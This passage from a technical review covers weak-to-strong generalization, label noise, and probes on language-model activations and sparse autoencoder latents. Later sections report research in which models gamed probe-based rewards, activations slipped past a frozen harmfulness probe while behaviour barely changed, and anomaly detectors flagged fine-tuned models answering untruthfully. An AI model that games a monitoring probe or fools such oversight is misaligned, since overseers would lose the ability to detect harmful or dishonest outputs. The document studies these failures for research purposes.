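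The remaining error comes from the prediction being shrunk toward zero, which would do no harm if only the sign of $y$ mattered. But a richer representation can make the strong model less accurate. If it also had a principal feature for $\zeta$, it could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly and would have the full error of 0.40.

The size of $P_s(I-P_w)$ is the largest effect it could have on any label pattern, and one can compute it without labels. Xue and colleagues tested whether this number predicts the student's error when the strong model stays the same and the supervisor changes. They used 150 small transformers to supervise MolBERT, 22 text-embedding models to supervise a stronger one on moral judgements, and 28 language models to supervise Qwen-7B on three of the datasets from Burns and colleagues. The rank correlation was strong in all three settings, including the last, where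 they fine-tuned the whole student. Among the smaller language models, the number predicted the student's error much better than model size did. However, it is useful only for comparing supervisors and does not give the student's accuracy. It also depends on two settings that the theory does not specify, one of which determines how many directions count as principal.

### Fitting every wrong label and still predicting well

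A student with more features than training examples can fit every label exactly, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this benign overfitting if the student still predicts well on new examples, and harmful overfitting if it does not.

Benign overfitting occurs in the example from Xue and colleagues. Besides the feature equal to $y$, the strong student model has a very large number of faint features that contain only noise. Training uses these to fit the leftover $0.49\zeta$ in each label, so the student matches its supervisor almost perfectly on the training data. On a new example the noise features take new values and contribute almost nothing, so the error is still 0.16.

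Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that this can happen even when the supervisor is barely better than guessing. Both models have random (Gaussian) features, and the true class is the sign of one of them. That feature belongs to a small group with higher variance than the rest, and the group stands out more in the strong model. The student fits every weak label exactly, using the smallest possible weights. Its score on a new example is then a multiple of the true feature plus noise. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the first part to the second,

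$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan(\lambda),$$

which is 53% for $\lambda = 0.1$, 75% for $\lambda = 1$ and 97% for $\lambda = 10$. Each weak label leans only very slightly towards the truth, but the lean accumulates over many labels, while the supervisor's errors are spread over a huge number of faint features.

The student's accuracy depends on the number of weak labels. Suppose the supervisor is trained on $n$ clean labels and both models have about $n^2$ features. The high-variance group has about $n^{0.5}$ features in each model, and accounts for a share $n^{-0.8}$ of the total variance in the strong model and $n^{-1.05}$ in the weak one. As $n$ grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%. The student's accuracy also approaches 50% if it has fewer than about $n^{1.15}$ weak labels, but approaches 100% if it has between $n^{1.15}$ and $n^{1.3}$. The strong model would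 need only about $n^{0.6}$ clean labels to do as well.

The student fails if it has too few weak labels, or if its features are no better than the supervisor's. Wu and Sahai also expect it to imitate the supervisor once the labels far outnumber the features, because it then has no spare features to absorb the errors. In simulations with 50 clean labels, the student's accuracy rose gradually as they added weak labels, rather than jumping as it does in the theorem, which applies as $n$ grows without limit.

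### Scarce data, abundant data and overtraining

The students above have fixed features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that learns its features during training. The data are artificial images with three patches each. Two patches contain signals that indicate the class, and the third contains random noise, like the background of a photograph. A signal can be easy or hard. Hard signals appear with either a positive or a negative sign, so their effects cancel on average in a linear supervisor. A student with one nonlinear layer can use separate filters for the two signs.

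The supervisor can label images almost perfectly when at least one signal is easy, but it has to guess when both are hard. In one simulation, 40% of the images had two easy signals, 30% had one easy and one hard, and 30% had two hard ones. The supervisor's best possible accuracy was therefore 85%, and it reached 85.1%.

The student learns the hard signals from the mixed images, as Shin and colleagues propose. Per 100 images, the 30 mixed ones contain 30 hard patches with correct labels. The 30 hard-only images contain 60 hard patches, and the supervisor, which is guessing, gives about half of them the wrong label. Hard patches therefore have a correct label about twice as often as a wrong one. The mechanism would fail if the supervisor mislabeled every hard-only image, because 60 hard patches would then have wrong labels and only 30 would have correct ones.

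When data are scarce, the student fits its labels mainly by memorising the noise patch of each image, and it eventually fits all of them. Whether this is benign depends on

$$\frac{n\, p_b^2\, \lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

where $n$ is the number of weak labels, $p_b$ the share of mixed images, $\lVert\nu\rVert$ the strength of a hard signal, $\sigma$ the noise level and $d$ the number of values in a patch. If the ratio is above a certain constant, the student's error is close to zero. If it is below another constant, the student is wrong on at least 12% as many images as there are hard-only ones. In the simulation, 75 labels gave a ratio of about 0.5, and the student was no better than its supervisor. With 2,000 labels the ratio was 13.5 and the student overtook it.

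When data are abundant, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorises much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point in training, the student predicts the true class of every training image, even the mislabelled ones, and is nearly perfect on new images. They observed this with 20,000 labels, but further training reduced the student's accuracy to about the supervisor's level or lower. They have not proved that this decline must happen. Their explanation is that once the student fits the correct labels well, those labels hardly affect its weights. The wrong labels then dominate the updates, and the student starts to lose the hard signals. This would explain why some of the students trained by Burns and colleagues were most accurate partway through training.

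Oh and colleagues also tested these predictions on handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard signals, added noisy borders, and joined pairs of digits that were both odd or both even. The models had to tell odd pairs from even ones.

| Weak labels | Supervisor | Student after full training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
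| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The gain rises and then falls, as expected. But the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points over five runs, so the fall could be due to chance.

### Random errors, systematic errors and missing clean labels

In all of these models, the supervisor's label is a fixed function of the input, so whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on the student. In the example from Xue and colleagues, $\zeta$ is a random error for a student that has no feature for it and a systematic error for a student that has one. The table compares the predictions for the two kinds of error.

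| Theory | Random errors | Systematic errors | Measurable without clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Disappear with unlimited data | Remain as far as the student's class can express them | Disagreement, but not whether the class contains the truth |
| Lang and colleagues | Corrected, since most neighbours have correct labels | Remain if whole neighbourhoods are mislabelled | The student's consistency between neighbours, but not expansion |
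| Xue and colleagues | Do little harm, even if the student fits them in training | Remain if they lie in the strong model's principal directions | Overlap of the representations, but not how much of the truth lies in it |
| Wu and Sahai | Left out as the easier case | Corrected if they are faint in the strong features and weak labels are plentiful | Variance of the features, but not which one is the true one |
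| Oh and colleagues | Corrected if enough mixed images have correct labels, though overtraining can undo this | Learned if they outnumber correct labels for the same signal | Fit to the weak labels, but not the best time to stop |

The first column agrees with the image experiments, where the relative signal strength stays positive for random errors until the correct label is no longer the most common one.

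The last column shows a common gap, and in 2026 Li and Cai proved that more unlabelled data cannot close it. They construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisor labels and student predictions, in which the disagreement between student and supervisor is 1. The supervisor's labels contain a component $v$ that the student cannot express. In the first situation the truth also contains $v$, so the student drops something correct and its squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's. In the second the truth contains $-v$, and the student's squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's. Without clean labels, any method for deciding whether the student has improved on the supervisor must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations.

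Extra knowledge can remove the ambiguity. If the truth is known to lie in a linear student's class, the disagreement alone gives the exact gain. If the supervisor's training rule is known, such as a least-squares fit to the truth on known features, its labels reveal part of the truth. Li and Cai prove that this determines the gain only if the student's predictions have no component in the directions that the supervisor's rule discards. Otherwise, determining the gain requires clean labels, and the number needed to tell whether the student beats its supervisor grows as the gain approaches zero.

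## A sparse feature that found errors in a grammar dataset

A probe can copy a label error only if its features can express that error, so a probe with fewer features should copy fewer errors. Wang and Zhang reduced the features for photographs by keeping only the directions along which the photographs vary most. For language models, researchers have tried directions from a sparse autoencoder. Many of these correspond to something a person can name, such as basketball or ungrammatical text.

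### Splitting activations into sparse latents

A language model seems to represent far more features than there are numbers in a layer's activations. It can do this by giving the features slightly overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Each number then mixes many features, so it is hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give its usual form. It turns an activation vector $a$ into a much longer list $f$, then rebuilds the activations from that list:

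$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f$ is a latent. The function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero, so on any given text most latents are off and a few "fire". Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes to the rebuilt activations. Training minimises

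$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

where $S$ penalises lists in which many latents are active. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few latents. Training needs only the activations that the model computes on ordinary text, so label errors cannot affect it.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Less than a year later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

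In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better when trained on SAE latents. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and took the roughly 3,500 numbers that one layer computes at the last token. Existing SAEs expanded these into about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. They then fitted logistic regression to only the $k$ latents whose average value differed most between the two labelled classes, mostly using $k = 16$ or $k = 128$.

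A probe on all 3,500 numbers can fit all 1,024 labels, including the wrong ones, unless a penalty on large weights prevents it. The $k/n$ rule for least squares implies that about 12.5% of the random error remains in the fit with 128 latents, 1.6% with 16, and 0.1% with one.

The rule leaves out one step, because the noisy labels also choose the latents. Suppose the two classes are equally common and a share $r$ of the labels flips at random. If a latent's true class averages are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, the expected difference between the labelled classes is

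$$\big[(1-r)\mu_1 + r\mu_0\big] - \big[r\mu_1 + (1-r)\mu_0\big] = (1-2r)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If 30% of labels are flipped at random, every latent's difference shrinks to 40% of its true size, so the ranking stays the same apart from sampling noise. Systematic errors can change the ranking. If an annotator marks long sentences as ungrammatical, a latent for length will show a larger difference and may rank above one for grammar.

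### The grammar dataset

CoLA is a widely used set of English sentences from linguistics publications, each labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent in the million-latent SAE that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Its AUC on the CoLA labels was 0.76. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random example of the target class higher than a random example of the other class, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

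The latent fired on some sentences that CoLA labels grammatical. Many of these looked like labelling errors, such as "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco". Ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations found such errors too. The sentences where its predictions most confidently contradicted the labels included the tobacco sentence, "Rub the cloth on the baby torn" and "Susan hopes herself to sleep".

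To estimate how many labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences, and treated the majority vote as the clean label. By this standard, 25% of the CoLA labels were wrong. In a similar check by CoLA's creators in 2019, the combined judgement of native English speakers differed from the labels on 13% of sentences.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained three classifiers on the original labels: logistic regression on the raw activations, a probe on 128 latents, and a classifier that used only the grammar latent. They scored each against the vote on held-out sentences. On sentences where the vote differed from the CoLA label, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by the 128-latent probe, with logistic regression well behind. We would expect this order if probes with fewer features reproduce fewer label errors.

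### What equal accuracy implies

On the full held-out set, however, the three classifiers and the original labels were all about equally accurate, so the result on the mislabelled sentences supports only limited conclusions.

Let $v$ be a classifier's accuracy on the quarter of sentences that the vote calls mislabelled, and $u$ its accuracy on the rest. The original labels are right on 75% of sentences, so a classifier with the same overall accuracy has

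$$0.75\,u + 0.25\,v = 0.75, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad u = 1 - \frac{v}{3}.$$

For every three points of accuracy the single latent gains over logistic regression on the mislabelled quarter, it loses one point on the other three quarters. Those quarters contain three times as many sentences, so the number of sentences gained equals the number lost. The table shows this for 1,000 sentences, assuming for illustration that logistic regression is right on 30% of the mislabelled sentences and the single latent on 60%.

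| Classifier | Wrong labels it corrects (of 250) | Correct labels it contradicts (of 750) | Sentences right by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoLA labels | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Logistic regression | 75 | 75 | 750 |
| Single latent | 150 | 150 | 750 |
| Coin flip | 125 | 375 | 500 |

If overall accuracy is 75% and $v$ is above zero, either trained classifier is right half the time when it disagrees with a label. The single latent corrects more errors than logistic regression because it disagrees with more labels, but its corrections are no more reliable. In this example, logistic regression classifies fewer than half of the mislabelled sentences correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

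The classifiers do help find errors. One with 75% accuracy contradicts wrong labels three times as often as correct ones, whereas a coin flip contradicts both at the same rate. Compared with reading at random, someone rechecking CoLA by hand would find about twice as many errors per sentence by starting where either classifier disagrees with the label. But replacing the labels with the latent's predictions would not make the dataset more accurate.

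All of this assumes that the vote is correct, but some of its judgements are doubtful. Of the five sentences labelled grammatical on which the latent fired most strongly, one ends "and seduce Ishtar he did" and another ends "and free the animals he will". English speakers can move a verb phrase to the front in this way, so the linguists' labels were correct, but the three language models voted both sentences ungrammatical. In the first version of the experiment, the prompt also asked the models to check punctuation, which CoLA's labels were never meant to cover.

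The latent and the vote both come from language models, so they may both tend to treat rare constructions as errors. The vote would then count some of the latent's mistakes as successes. Goel and colleagues found that capable language models make similar mistakes, which makes this more likely. It also means that three models provide less independent evidence than three unrelated judges would.

The human check suggests that a different set of clean labels could turn a tie into a clear win for logistic regression. If the rates of 25% and 13% both hold for the whole dataset, the models rejected a label that people accepted on at least 12% of sentences, or nearly half of the supposed errors. In the example above, the single latent contradicts 300 labels per 1,000. If only 130 labels are wrong, it must be mistaken at least 170 times, so its accuracy can be at most 83%, below the 87% of the original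 labels. If it contradicts the real errors and the other supposed errors equally often, its accuracy is about 73%, while logistic regression reaches about 80%.

### Flipped labels on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including spotting spam, identifying a historical figure's nationality and judging whether one sentence implies another. They randomly flipped training labels at eleven noise levels from 0 to 50%, and tested on clean labels. At every noise level, a probe on 128 latents was no better on average than logistic regression on the raw activations. The same was true on Llama-3.1-8B, with a different family of SAEs.

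In the larger study, probes on latents lost the advantage they had shown in the team's first results, which covered about 60 datasets. In those first results, the probes beat logistic regression on at least 40% of the datasets when 30% of labels were flipped, and on more than 60% at higher noise levels.

Outside the noise test, the researchers compared two sets of methods instead of single methods. The first set had five kinds of ordinary probe, and the second added probes on latents. For each dataset, they used whichever method in the set scored best on validation data. With plenty of balanced, correctly labelled data, they chose a probe on latents for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the first set. Adding probes on latents did not help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either.

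They could not use this procedure to study label noise, because the validation labels were noisy too. Random flips do not change which of two classifiers has the higher expected score, but they make the difference hard to see. In a balanced two-class task,

$$\text{expected noisy AUC} = r + (1-2r)\,\text{AUC}.$$

With 30% of labels flipped, true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.88 fall to 0.660 and 0.652, so the gap between the two classifiers shrinks from 2 points to 0.8. The researchers held out a fifth of the data for validation, or about 205 of 1,024 examples. By a standard approximation, the sampling error in one classifier's score on that set rises from about 2.2 points with clean labels to 3.8 with noisy ones. Scoring both classifiers on the same examples cancels part of this error, but choosing between them is still close to guessing.

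Systematic errors are a worse problem because more validation data doesn't help. In the CoLA example, logistic regression matches 85% of the original labels and the single latent matches 70%. Held-out CoLA labels would therefore favour logistic regression even if the latent classified grammaticality more accurately. For this reason, Kantamneni and colleagues picked one probe of each type in advance for their noise test, as someone without clean labels would have to.

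### Why sparse latents did not help more

The penalty on large weights already gives a probe on the raw activations some protection against noisy labels. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, this penalty worked slightly better than removing directions. Using only a few latents also discards information, which matters when no latent fits the task.

A latent can be narrower than its description suggests. One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. Another separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Logistic regression relied on punctuation too, so neither probe had learned much about writing style.

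*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026) found the same kind of problem in SAEs trained using the rewards that a model had earned for its answers. Some latents separated good answers from bad ones, but they mostly responded to whether an answer was complete, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. A classifier based on word frequencies separated the answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83.

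The SAEs may also fail to recover the model's features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, enough for at most a quarter of the features to have their own, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. None of the five SAE designs recovered the features perfectly, and the SAEs that reconstructed the activations best did not have the most accurate latents.

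A probe can be restricted to a single direction without an SAE. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) used 600 labelled texts to choose the best single latent for each class, then did the same with the coordinates that the SAEs had been trained to reconstruct. On 1,200 other texts, the coordinates detected the classes better than the latents did, so sparse training gave no advantage, although the comparison is imperfect because the two methods chose from different numbers of candidates.

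Better SAEs might still change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight but not statistically significant improvement over time. They also note that even a perfect list of the model's features might help a probe only a little.

### Favourable results for classification and steering

Anthropic's interpretability team reported better results in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful questions about biological weapons, using each latent's highest value in the prompt. These probes matched or slightly beat probes on raw activations when the test prompts were machine-written, but did slightly worse on prompts written by people. Their largest advantage came when the researchers translated the test prompts into other languages and encodings, with an AUC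 of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation probes.

Bricken and colleagues also used the latents to find a flaw in the training data. One latent that fired on requests for academic formatting counted strongly towards "harmless", because harmless prompts in the dataset contained such requests more often. When the researchers added formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, the probe on latents and the probe on raw activations both classified almost all of them as harmless. This false clue was much easier to find with the latents than with raw activations.

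The researchers presented this as preliminary work, and it covered one topic with no deliberate label errors. Kantamneni and colleagues think the comparison also unfairly favored the latents. Taking the highest value across a prompt suits latents, which are usually zero, but works poorly for raw activations. On 60 of their own datasets, probes on latents beat ordinary probes 2.2% of the time when both used only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the probes on latents could use the whole prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too, through learned weights on its tokens.

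Latents have also helped with steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it writes. They often find the vector by comparing texts that show a trait, such as flattery, with texts that do not. The result can include irrelevant differences between the two sets. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to reduce these. They picked the latents that best separated the two sets, multiplied their values by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, and rebuilt the activations:

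$$h' = h + (m-1)\sum_{j \in I} a_j\, d_j.$$

Here $I$ is the set of chosen latents, $a_j$ is the value of latent $j$, and $d_j$ is its direction. The chosen latents then dominate the difference between the sets.

They tested six traits on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts each, and counted how many more responses showed the trait after steering. Denoising raised the average success rate from 9.7% to 18.7% for vectors taken from linear probes, and from 19.0% to 25.7% for vectors computed as the difference between the two sets' averages. The rate rose in all twelve comparisons, by 2 to 16 points, though 2 points is only one response out of 50. Switching to the simpler difference vector without denoising helped about as much as denoising a probe vector. The method also adds two settings, with 35 combinations on this model, so some of the gain could be luck if they used the same 50 prompts to choose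 the combination.

Zhao and colleagues checked their explanation by amplifying the latents they had not chosen. Steering usually got worse, as expected, but sometimes it worked about as well as before. The noise in this experiment consists of irrelevant differences between texts, and the results do not show whether the method can correct wrong labels.

### Features as a training signal

A probe's output can also serve as a label. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses probes on a pretrained model to spread preference labels to new examples, then fine-tunes on the resulting labels. Reinforcement learning repeatedly changes a model to raise its score, which could make the probe's feature a worse guide to the behaviour it originally tracked.

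In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes in this way to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in the model's answers with web searches, then trained small probes on Gemma's ordinary activations, without an SAE, to predict Gemini's verdicts. One probe flagged claims that were probably false, with an AUC of 0.94. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and two further probes scored its retractions and corrections. Those scores were part of the reward.

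The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Ten of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model made about 31% fewer false claims with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so training accounts for only part of the improvement.

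The probes detected information that the model's written output conveyed poorly. When Prasad and colleagues generated 256 possible responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one, the success rate was nearly 15 points higher than when they used Gemma's written grades. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini.

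Optimisation did little visible damage to the reward probes. The responses selected using the probes were equally good whether the probes ran on activations from the original model or the trained one. The trained model also made as many claims per answer as before, so it had not raised its score by saying less. The probes may have stayed reliable partly because they ran on a frozen copy of the original model during training. The model being trained could affect the copy's activations only through the text it wrote. Prasad and colleagues warn that stronger optimisation might still teach a model to write text that the probes score too highly.

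Gemini supplied the probes' training labels and also judged the final answers. If it consistently accepted some kinds of false claim, the probes could have learned to reward them, and the evaluation would have counted them as true. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

Training has a different effect when the probe reads the model being trained. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments on Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. The researchers trained a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses, then trained the model to lower the probe's harmfulness score. When the probe was frozen, the loss fell to zero, but the responses still averaged above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had crossed the probe's fixed boundary while the model's behaviour changed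 little.

The researchers then updated the probe after every training step, using the same labelled responses, so that it followed the feature as the feature moved. This time, harmful compliance fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of probes.

New linear probes could also still detect both features after training. Their AUCs were 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. But responses with lower harmfulness scores were not always good. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and often answered a different question or produced broken text, because the probe's labels showed what to avoid but not what to write instead.

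## Correct features inside models trained on wrong labels

A model that learns from wrong labels tends to give wrong answers. Training may have erased the feature for the correct answer, or left it intact and changed only how the later layers turn it into an output. In the second case, someone could still recover the correct answer from the activations.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

To find out which of these happens, Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make known mistakes. They assembled 12 sets of questions with two possible answers each. Every question has a correct label and a second label that follows a wrong rule. Five of the rules are:

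| Question | Wrong rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the first digit is one too high (34 + 25 = 69) |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's largest city |
| Did this author write this book? | Yes, if the author's first name is right |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of about 2,000 positive words |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | The answer depends only on whether the second contains a word such as "not" |

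The other seven datasets cover city locations and populations, science questions and four more kinds of arithmetic.

Each prompt names either Alice or Bob. The training labels are correct when the prompt names Alice and follow the wrong rule when it names Bob. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which gave them 96 "quirky" models. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

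They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The model's own answer matches the correct answer in Alice's prompts but not in Bob's, so this test shows which of the two a probe has learned. In a harder test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check simple answers but have to rely on the probe for the rest.

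Mallen and colleagues measured the performance gap recovered (PGR), using AUC instead of accuracy. The gap ran from the score of a probe that had learned Bob's labels to the score of a probe that had learned the correct labels in Alice's prompts. In the harder test, these scores averaged 0.53 and 0.87, and the best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
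|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Two methods that find a direction without labels | 66% each | 54% each |

A contrast pair is two copies of a question, each followed by one of its two possible answers, and the probe uses the activations from both. A difference-in-means probe uses the direction from the average activations of one class to those of the other.

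Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on reviews but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On the capitals and authors datasets, the gap was so small that the percentages mean little.

Most of the shortfall came from choosing an imperfect direction. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's own prompts, it recovered 98% of the gap, so fine-tuning on Bob's labels had done almost no damage to the correct feature.

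The models also had a feature for Bob's mistakes. Probes trained to predict Bob's labels in Bob's prompts tended to also predict them in Alice's prompts, even though the model itself answered correctly there. Both features were available in both contexts, so the labels determined which one a probe found, and someone with only Bob's labels would have found the feature for his mistakes.

### Middle layers and an alarm for unusual activations

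Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer when the name changed to Bob, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance. If the best layer has an AUC of 0.90, for example, the threshold is $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.40 = 0.88$. This rule requires only labelled examples like those used to train the probe, with no labels for Bob's prompts.

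The same probes can also warn that a model may be answering untruthfully. For each of Alice's easy questions, Mallen and colleagues collected the probe outputs from all layers into a vector $x$. They computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors, then scored each new question by its distance from the usual pattern:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

A large distance means that the probe outputs are unusual, individually or in combination. The detectors had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's without any examples of untruthful behaviour to learn from. The best ones had an average AUC of 0.95 and were nearly perfect on most datasets. They can detect that something has changed, but they don't provide the correct answer.

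### Weak labels can make the correct answer easier to read

Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels can even improve a probe. Burns and colleagues tested this on some of their language tasks, using strong models and labels from weak supervisors. They trained linear probes on the strong model's final activations and compared the probes with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
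| Linear probe on the original model, clean labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with clean labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on clean labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the clean-label probe and clean-label fine-tuning. The resulting probe was clearly more accurate than the fine-tuned model's output. This fine-tuning evidently made the correct answer easier to express as a weighted sum of activations, even though the model's output reproduced some of the supervisor's mistakes.

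Burns and colleagues suggest first using weak labels to bring the concept into a linear form, then finding it with a simpler probe-based method. Their experiment supports the first step, but they used clean labels for the second. They also probed only the final activations, so a probe on another layer of the original model might have scored higher than 72%.

### Retraining the last layer

Burns and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on misleading clues in training data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that had learned to rely on such clues. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains images of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The labels are correct, but the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images, so a network can do well in training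 by relying mostly on the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks in the usual way, froze all but the last layer, and trained a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the clue no longer predicted the label. The table shows accuracy before and after this retraining, on average and in the group with the lowest accuracy, such as waterbirds on land.

| Dataset | Misleading clue | Worst group | Average |
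|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Groups mentioned | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The networks had learned useful features for the actual task, but their last layers gave too much weight to the clue. Average accuracy fell because the clue helps with typical examples.

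For Waterbirds, the useful features may have come from ImageNet pretraining, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on pairs of stacked pictures. The top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom one was harder to classify. When the top picture matched the label in every training example, the networks ignored the bottom one and scored 0% in the worst group. A probe could still identify the bottom picture well if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the top picture didn't match the label in 1% of the training examples, the probe did well on all three kinds of bottom picture. A network may therefore fail to learn the correct feature if a much easier one fits every label, but a few exceptions can be enough for the network to learn it.

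### Networks that memorised random labels

A network has to memorise random labels individually because they have no easy pattern to learn. *Extracting Latent Generalization from Models Trained with Noisy Labels*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that the layers of such networks can yield much better predictions than the networks' outputs. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) give detailed results for this approach in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*.

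They trained image networks from scratch until most had memorised nearly all of their training labels. They then grouped the training images by noisy label and found the main directions of variation in each group's activations at a given layer. These directions span a subspace for each class. A new image with activations $x$ goes to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with $x$, which is the class $c$ with the largest value of

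$$\sum_i (x \cdot p_i^c)^2,$$

where $p_1^c, p_2^c, \ldots$ are perpendicular unit vectors along that class's directions.

In the noisiest partly random condition, each label was replaced with a random one with probability 0.8. A random replacement is sometimes the original label, so about 72% of the labels were wrong. A simple network trained on handwritten digits classified 34% of test images correctly, while the subspace method, applied to the network's later layers, classified over 80% correctly. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, the figures were 25% and about 75%.

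The correct label was still the most common, with a probability of 28% compared with 8% for each of the nine others. The subspace method benefits because it pools thousands of images with the same label, much like a majority vote.

Much of the recovered accuracy had been visible in the network's output earlier in training. The digit network would have scored over 90% if training had stopped when its accuracy peaked. Some of the information may not come from training. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) found that the subspace method scored well above chance even on networks with random weights. With heavy label noise, some early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 gave better predictions than the network's own output did at any point in training. Those layers must have preserved information already in the images.

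The 2026 paper also shows that the damage from wrong labels can be confined to the output layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced each subspace with a single direction and used these directions as the output layer's weights. This improved accuracy in most of the networks without further training. The main exception was ResNet-18, which often got worse because its later layers were no better than its output.

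In small language models, the correct answer can disappear at the very end of the computation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. Early in training, the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums. Later it memorised the wrong answers.

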